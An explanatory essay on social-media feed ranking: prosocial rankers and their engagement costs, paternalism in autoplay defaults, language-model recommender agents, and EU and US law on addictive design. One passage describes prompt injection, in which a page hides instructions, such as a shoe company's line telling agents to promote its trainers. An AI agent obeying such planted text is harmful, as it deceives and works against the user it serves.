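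Some effects could go the other way. People who post would learn to game the classifiers. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly rewarded long comments, and using it on a platform would soon have led users to write them. People who enjoy a fight might move to another platform and find a more hostile crowd there. These losses could offset part of the gain, and only a trial on a whole platform, or perhaps on all its users in one country, would show how much.

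### The cost in time

Jason Burton, who led another experiment with alternative feeds, thinks platforms may hesitate to adopt feeds that threaten their business model, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. A company that earns money from attention will want to know how much of it they would lose by switching.

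In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the effect on use depended on the platform. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about 6.5% of average use) and 0.2 minutes on Reddit (11%), but rose by 0.32 minutes on X (11%). The changes in minutes are small because participants spent so little time in the browser. Across the three platforms, use fell by about 2%, which could be due to chance.

The headline figures for time need some caution because they are almost identical to those Stray and colleagues report for the first two rankers listed alone. A simple average of all five rankers gives a gain of only 0.13 minutes on X, and losses of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. The headline gain on X may therefore describe two rankers instead of five. However, four of the five did increase time on X, two of them significantly.

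Outsiders with a browser extension got people to spend more time on X than the company's own engineers did. This can happen because the feed that gets the most angry replies isn't necessarily the one people stay on longest. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can sometimes do more for society without doing less for its business.

Facebook seems to be closer to that point. Its loss is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which hiding hostile posts cut daily time there by about 9%. The paper's subtitle, which claims less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", overstates the result for Facebook. Meta's researchers considered a 0.03% rise in visits worth reporting, so the company would be unlikely to ignore a 6.5% fall in time spent.

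But the 6.5% loss came from a crude version. The two rankers that only reordered posts moved each post by an average of about 30% of the list's length, and a random shuffle would have moved it by about 33%. They kept the platform's selection of posts but discarded most of its order, even for posts about cookery and football. A company could leave those posts alone and adjust only the political ones, as the diversified feed on Bluesky did. It could also test hundreds of versions and keep the one that lost the fewest users.

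The Bluesky experiment provides little evidence on whether people would leave, because participants had to log in twice a day. About 17% of those on the diversified feed dropped out, compared with 20% on the engagement feed and 22% on the chronological one, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The ratings are still encouraging for a company worried about losing users, because participants enjoyed the diversified feed more.

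A less hostile feed therefore seems to hurt business less than is usually assumed. On Facebook the loss of engagement is real but might shrink with better engineering, and on X there may be no loss. Neither experiment measured advertising income, which depends on who sees the ads and what they buy as well as on how long they spend on the platform.

### Does a calmer feed silence justified anger?

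Some people are angry because someone has wronged them. If a platform demotes their anger, it may protect the people responsible. People who are content with how things are also find it easier to stay polite, so a ranker that rewards calm could favour the status quo without anyone intending it.

Stray and colleagues reply that disagreement and conflict are a basic part of democracy, and that they want to make conflict constructive, not get rid of it. Whether a ranker does this depends on its details. Their most successful reordering ranker gives a post up to a sixth of a point for each constructive quality, such as reasoning, respect or personal experience. It subtracts up to an eighth for an insult and another eighth for general toxicity, but only an eighteenth for moral outrage. Suppose the shopkeepers and the council are arguing about the bypass, and the classifiers score four posts as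 follows, with 1 as the maximum for each quality:

| Post | Classifier scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper uses traffic figures and her own takings to argue that the council's conduct is shameful | Reasoning 0.9, personal experience 0.6, outrage 0.9 | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 |
| The council thanks residents for their views | Respect 0.9 | 0.15 |
| The shopkeeper makes the same argument but calls the councillors liars | As in the first post, plus insult 0.8, toxicity 0.6 | 0.20 − 0.175 = 0.025 |
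| Someone merely abuses the councillors | Outrage 0.9, insult 0.9, toxicity 0.9 | −0.05 − 0.225 = −0.275 |

The angry but reasoned post comes first, ahead of the council's bland one, so this ranker does not suppress all anger. But the third post falls well below the council's because of one word. If the councillors did lie, that word is accurate, and the classifier cannot check whether they did. The objection is right about cases like this. A designer could reduce the problem by penalising insults aimed at ordinary voters more heavily than accusations against people in power, though the classifiers would then have to distinguish between the two.

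Bridging could also make it hard for a cause that most people dislike at first to find an audience, whatever the tone of its posts. A post about violence in prisons may get little approval from either side because neither cares much about prisoners. But bridging can help people challenge the powerful when both parties' supporters share the complaint. If shopkeepers of both parties oppose a bypass, their posts would do well even if they annoyed the developer.

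On Bluesky, ranking by engagement showed people much more moral outrage than a chronological feed did, whether or not the outrage was justified. A platform that removes this boost isn't suppressing anyone, any more than a newspaper is when it stops printing its angriest letters on the front page. In their reply to referees, Brady and colleagues said that their feed would still show "true disagreement and strong opinions". The objection about suppression has more force against rankers that show less anger than a chronological feed would.

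Even the Bluesky design has side effects that an activist might resent. About 10% of the posts classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically by adding a line of condemnation to a reasoned argument. The diversified feed had slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, partly because super posters write more constructive and more toxic posts than other people do. A strike organiser who posts hourly updates from a picket line would lose reach after the fifth update, even if every update was polite and accurate.

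Researchers can test whether a calmer feed makes people passive. In their weekly surveys, Brady and colleagues asked participants whether they would sign a petition or attend a rally for the moral position they believed in most strongly. Critics charge that a ranker that reduces hostility protects the status quo. That charge would be weaker if people's hostility fell while their answers to such questions stayed the same, and stronger if they became less willing to protest.

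## Who should decide what is good for users?

Researchers have tested calmer and more informative feeds on volunteers. A company that moved everybody to one would be deciding for people who never asked it to, including some who like their feed as it is. The same question would arise on a smaller scale if a video service's surveys suggested that people regret what they watch after midnight, and it considered turning off autoplay (which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it) at that time each night.

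### The objection to overriding people for their own good

A company may be right that a man of forty who is still watching at half past midnight would be better off asleep. But if it acts on that belief without asking him, it treats him as someone who can't decide how to spend his own time. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalism is wrong because one person substitutes her judgement for another's on a matter that is his to decide. If she is right, evidence that the man slept better does not answer the objection.

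The company's size makes the problem worse. If your sister hides your phone charger at bedtime, you can argue with her, and if she is wrong, only one person suffers. A platform that misjudges what is good for people makes the same mistake with a billion of them. Many won't know that it has made a decision, and they can't easily leave if their friends stay. "Good for users" is also vague enough to cover almost anything. A company allowed to demote harmful posts might demote articles that criticise it because it has come to believe they cause needless anxiety.

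Defenders of this objection can accept that ranking by clicks isn't neutral, since every ranking favours something. They can still deny that a company has the right to favour things on the grounds that it knows better than its users how they should live.

### Three ways to end autoplay at midnight

Nadia, who has an early start on Mondays, could tell the service on Sunday afternoon to stop autoplay at midnight. She may be annoyed when it stops, but the service is acting on her own judgement.

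The service could instead switch autoplay off at midnight for everyone and let anyone restore it with one tap. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of change a nudge, meaning that it alters what people are likely to do without forbidding anything or making it difficult. The objection still partly applies, because the company is acting on its own view about sleep and expects most people to leave the setting alone. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so the company should at least ask viewers the next day whether they were glad autoplay had been switched off.

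Either default leaves some people with a setting they don't want. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 viewers would rather have autoplay off after midnight, 600 would rather keep it on, and only one in twenty ever changes a setting. If autoplay starts on, 20 of the 400 switch it off and 380 are left with it on. If it starts off, 30 of the 600 switch it on and 570 are left with it off. Starting with autoplay on gives fewer people the wrong setting, but some of those 380 lose an hour's sleep, while the 570 would only have to tap to play the next video.

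Finally, the service could remove autoplay after midnight and offer no way to restore it. The objection applies in full here, because this overrides people who want autoplay. A nurse who gets home from a late shift at midnight would never have set the limit herself and could have undone the nudge, but she cannot turn autoplay back on. The override is still mild, since she can start each video by hand. Locking the whole app until six in the morning would be much more serious.

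### How far the replies go

Defenders of welfare-directed design often reply that some ordering is unavoidable. When a video ends, the service must either play another or stop, so it can't leave people alone. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all defaults, but it doesn't show that the company should choose the default, since it could ask each user at sign-up. It also doesn't justify overriding users' choices, because nothing forces a company to remove the setting that lets them change the default.

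Another reply is that people sometimes choose to restrict themselves in advance. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set time limits they couldn't lift on the spot. A company that enforces such a limit is following the user's instructions, but the fact that most people in a study chose limits doesn't justify imposing them on everyone else. Even for those who did choose a limit, the earlier decision isn't always the better one. A woman who set an eleven o'clock limit in March may be sitting up with a sick child in June. An exception for her would also let through people who falsely claim to have a sick child, so designers have to settle for something like a short delay before the limit lifts.

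A more damaging reply to the companies is that engagement ranking already steers people. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on European platform law, describes infinite scroll, autoplay and intense personalisation as ways of steering people's behaviour and goals over time. A company that added autoplay to keep people watching therefore has a weak case for arguing that removing it interferes with users' freedom.

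This justifies removing an influence more easily than adding one. If the service replaced the midnight clips with talks about sleep, it could not claim to be only undoing its earlier work. Steering people for profit is also a different wrong from steering them for their own good. A shopkeeper who puts chocolate by the till wants your money but doesn't claim to know how you should live, and some people prefer that to a company that tries to improve them. A platform's great influence over its users may be a reason to reduce that influence, whatever its purpose.

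### Why children are different

Mill meant his argument for liberty to apply only to adults. Children are still learning to judge what is good for them, and adults already decide their bedtimes, so stopping a twelve-year-old's autoplay at midnight does not insult her. Some teenagers are online at that hour. According to TRT World, a European Commission spokesperson said that TikTok was the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU, and that 7% of those aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it.

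A rule for all children can solve a problem that parents cannot solve by setting limits one family at a time. A child who is the only one in her class without an app may be worse off than if everybody had it, as the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study felt about TikTok.

The objection gets stronger as children get older. The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, allows for this by treating age groups differently. Under-13s generally could not have their own social media accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could use a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, and from 15 they could open an account without permission (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Mini accounts would be limited to one hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

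Protecting children also affects adults. The proposal's design rules would apply to every user unless the service had established that the person was over 18. An adult who didn't want to prove their age would get a feed designed for a teenager.

Parents are not always the right people to decide either. If a sixteen-year-old has an illness or a faith that her parents won't discuss, she may have good reason not to ask their permission to hear from others who share it. There is also less evidence about children than the strength of people's feelings suggests. Allcott and colleagues' findings on self-control, for example, come only from adults.

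### The platform, the user, the state or a competitor

Platforms have the data and the engineers, and only they can change a feed for everyone at once. That matters if, as some researchers hope, a calmer feed would lead politicians and activists to write less hostile posts. But a platform earns money from the attention it would have to give up, and users can't vote its managers out. Even a well-meaning company may hesitate to make the change if it expects people to leave for a rival with a more tempting feed.

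Letting each user decide avoids the charge of paternalism, but it works less well in practice because few people use the controls they have. Individuals also can't solve problems that many people create together. For example, a student can't make TikTok less necessary on campus by changing her own settings, and a resident can't save the town's reservoir by asking for more council news.

A public body can set rules for every competitor at once, so no company loses visitors by acting first, and voters can eventually replace the people in charge. But a government that decides which posts are good for people could use that power against its critics. The danger is smaller when it regulates features rather than content. A rule about autoplay applies equally to a comedy sketch and a speech by the opposition, whereas a rule against distressing videos could cover footage of a war that the government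 doesn't want people to see.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and others have proposed "middleware", independent services that rank a platform's posts for the user. A newspaper, a church or a start-up could each offer a feed, and users could choose and switch between them. This suits a society that disagrees about the good life, since people need not agree on one ranking. Bluesky already lets outsiders supply feeds. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) say in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* that the idea has largely stalled elsewhere because platforms won't share the records of behaviour that a good recommender needs. The platforms cite competition and data-protection law.

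Competition from outside feed providers would spread power more widely, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone used that power for the user's good. The providers would be competing for attention too, and a user at midnight might pick the feed that is hardest to stop scrolling. Most people would probably stay with whatever feed the platform gave them first.

### A language model that chooses for you

Lazar and colleagues think language models could overcome the shortage of data. A conventional recommender works out what a post is about and who might like it largely from how millions of people have reacted to similar posts, so the largest platform tends to have the best recommender. A language model can read the post itself, and the user can tell it what they want. A small company, or eventually a program on the user's own device, could make good recommendations without a platform's records.

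Some systems, such as *CTRL-Rec*, already use a language model to score posts inside an ordinary recommender. Lazar and colleagues are more interested in an agent that runs the whole process. It would keep a description of the user's preferences and any wider social values it should respect, which the user could read and correct. It would also record what the user had seen lately, so that it could detect when the feed was becoming repetitive. It would search for material, including on the open web, then use the description and the record to decide what to show and in what order.

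Nadia might tell such an agent that she wants news of her team, good writing about partition and anything important from her friends, but no clips after eleven on weeknights. It would check the club's website, a few history journals and the networks her friends use, and put the results in one list. If a post puzzled her, she could ask why it was there and change the description that led to it. Lazar (2024) calls such agents "Attention Guardians" in *Frontier AI Ethics*.

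An agent would give users more control over their feeds. At present, a user who wants a different feed has to scroll differently for weeks and hope that the recommendations change, whereas an agent could follow an instruction at once. It could also aim at what Lazar and colleagues call considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. But somebody has to estimate what those choices would be. If Nadia asks for clips at ten past midnight, against a rule she set earlier, the agent must follow either the request or the rule. If it refuses, it may be enforcing her own decision or overriding a new one, and it may be unable to tell which.

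The agent would also be open to "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in a web page and an agent that reads the page follows them as if they came from its user. A shoe company could plant a line telling every agent to recommend its new trainers. Lazar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no language model was immune. They think the threat is serious but not clearly worse than the manipulation people face today. That seems fair for an agent that only draws up a reading list, but less convincing for one that can also send messages or spend money. Any agent of this kind would also hold an unusually frank description of its user.

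Lazar and colleagues admit they have no easy answer for people who find it tiring to explain what they want. They are more confident about filter bubbles, because most people don't isolate themselves in one even now and can ask an agent for variety. But Milli and colleagues built a feed from users' own answers and it was one-sided, which gives some reason to doubt this. Someone who asks an agent for sensible political commentary may get a similarly one-sided feed.

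Power could also pass from the platforms to whoever supplies the agents. Lazar and colleagues accept that agents could give technology companies finer control over people's lives. Lazar also expects the big platforms to stop agents from browsing on users' behalf, which would confine them mostly to open networks. An agent that serves one person faithfully does nothing for the town with the reservoir. It could give weight to the town's interests, but someone would have to decide how much, and whether the user could set that weight to zero. Lazar and colleagues say that only building and testing complete systems can settle these doubts.

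### Choice and welfare in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, protects both choice and welfare in separate articles. Article 27 requires platforms, apart from small ones, to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count for more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option not based on profiling. A chronological feed would qualify, and so would a list of the most popular posts in the country, though some users might like that list less than the personalised feed.

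Articles 34 and 35 protect welfare by requiring the same large companies to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services create, including risks to elections, public debate and people's physical and mental well-being. The companies must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, which may include changing the ranking. The company therefore makes the first judgement about what is harmful, and the European Commission can reject it.

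The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024. Two years later, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It suggested changes including disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks, including at night (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In July the Commission reached a similar finding about Meta (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). In November it found that TikTok had also failed to deal with "rabbit holes", in which the feed repeatedly shows young or vulnerable people material that may damage their mental health.

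All these findings are preliminary, and none appears to have led to a final decision by early December 2026. The companies can reply before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*, reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false". Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, argues that enforcement is slow because regulators must prove a breach without having set clear standards beforehand. Dittmer works for Amnesty International, which campaigned against TikTok's design, but the dates support the claim that enforcement is slow.

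Two proposals would set more specific rules. They are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Article 9 of the KIDS Act would forbid social media and video platforms to design or run their services in ways likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. Its examples include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks.

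The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would mostly give adults the option to turn such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered switching them off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly because this would disrupt business models and users' experience of the services. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted people to have to opt in. These respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights network EDRi, fears a repeat of cookie banners, with companies making the choice so tedious that people blame the law.

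The Commission's idea of addictive design resembles the two-selves model. Its consultation, as quoted by the law firm Osborne Clarke, described features that make people spend more time and money online "than intended". The proposal also counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A company would then not be allowed to unfairly distort a viewer's decision to stay for another video, even though the viewer pays nothing. Neither proposal is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have not agreed to them. The Digital Fairness Act would apply only a year after it came into force.

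### American laws on addictive feeds

American states have concentrated on children. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's permission. New York passed a similar law the same year. Roughly, the California law covers any feed that selects or ranks other users' posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has asked to follow. The definition is based on personalisation, so nobody has to show that a feed is addictive. It would probably include a feed ranked by a teenager's own value sliders, but not a chronological feed full of quarrels.

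In August 2026 a judge refused to block California's addictive-feeds law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, the judge described personalised feeds for minors as a "mirror" of users' own interests, not as speech protected by the US Constitution. The digital rights group EFF disagrees, arguing that the law infringes teenagers' right to receive recommended posts from other people (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*).

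In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts by its own standards as a form of expression, but left open the status of feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. A company that says its feed only mirrors what users choose therefore weakens its claim to free speech protection. If it says that its ranking expresses its own judgement, it can't also say that it leaves judgement to its users. Real feeds aren't mirrors in any case, because companies decide how much each action counts, for example by counting a reply as ten likes. Under the reasoning in *Moody*, a feed deliberately designed to promote users' welfare might have a better claim to protection than one that follows their clicks.

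Other courts have sided with the states. A federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors in June, although Techdirt complained that the judges had relied on selected horror stories and ignored evidence that the issue is more complicated. In October another appeals court found Florida's restrictions likely to be constitutional, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). The court also rejected a challenge to Georgia's law on under-16s.

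The industry group NetChoice is still fighting an Arkansas law that would ban algorithms or features that could "cause" a user to become addicted, develop an eating disorder or commit suicide (MediaPost, *NetChoice To Court*, 2026). It is also challenging a Minnesota law that requires mental health warnings on login pages. NetChoice says that law would turn companies into "mouthpieces" for the state (Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*).

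| Law | Position in December 2026 | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | In force | Users' choice |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | In force, with preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta | Welfare of users and society |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (the off switch) | Proposed | Adults' choice, with their welfare as the reason |
| KIDS Act, Article 9 | Proposed | Children's welfare |
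| California SB 976 | Survived a request to block it; litigation continues | Children's welfare, through their parents' choice |
| Arkansas law on harmful algorithms | Under challenge | Users' welfare |
| Minnesota warning labels | Under challenge | Informed choice |

European law mostly lets adults choose for themselves and protects children more directly, but the Commission has been inconsistent. The changes it wants from TikTok under the DSA, such as an end to infinite scroll and effective breaks at night, would affect adults as well as children. Nine months after suggesting them, it proposed a law that would leave adults to switch such features off themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether companies could then cite the switch as a defence when regulators accuse them of manipulation, and wants the proposed law to rule this out.
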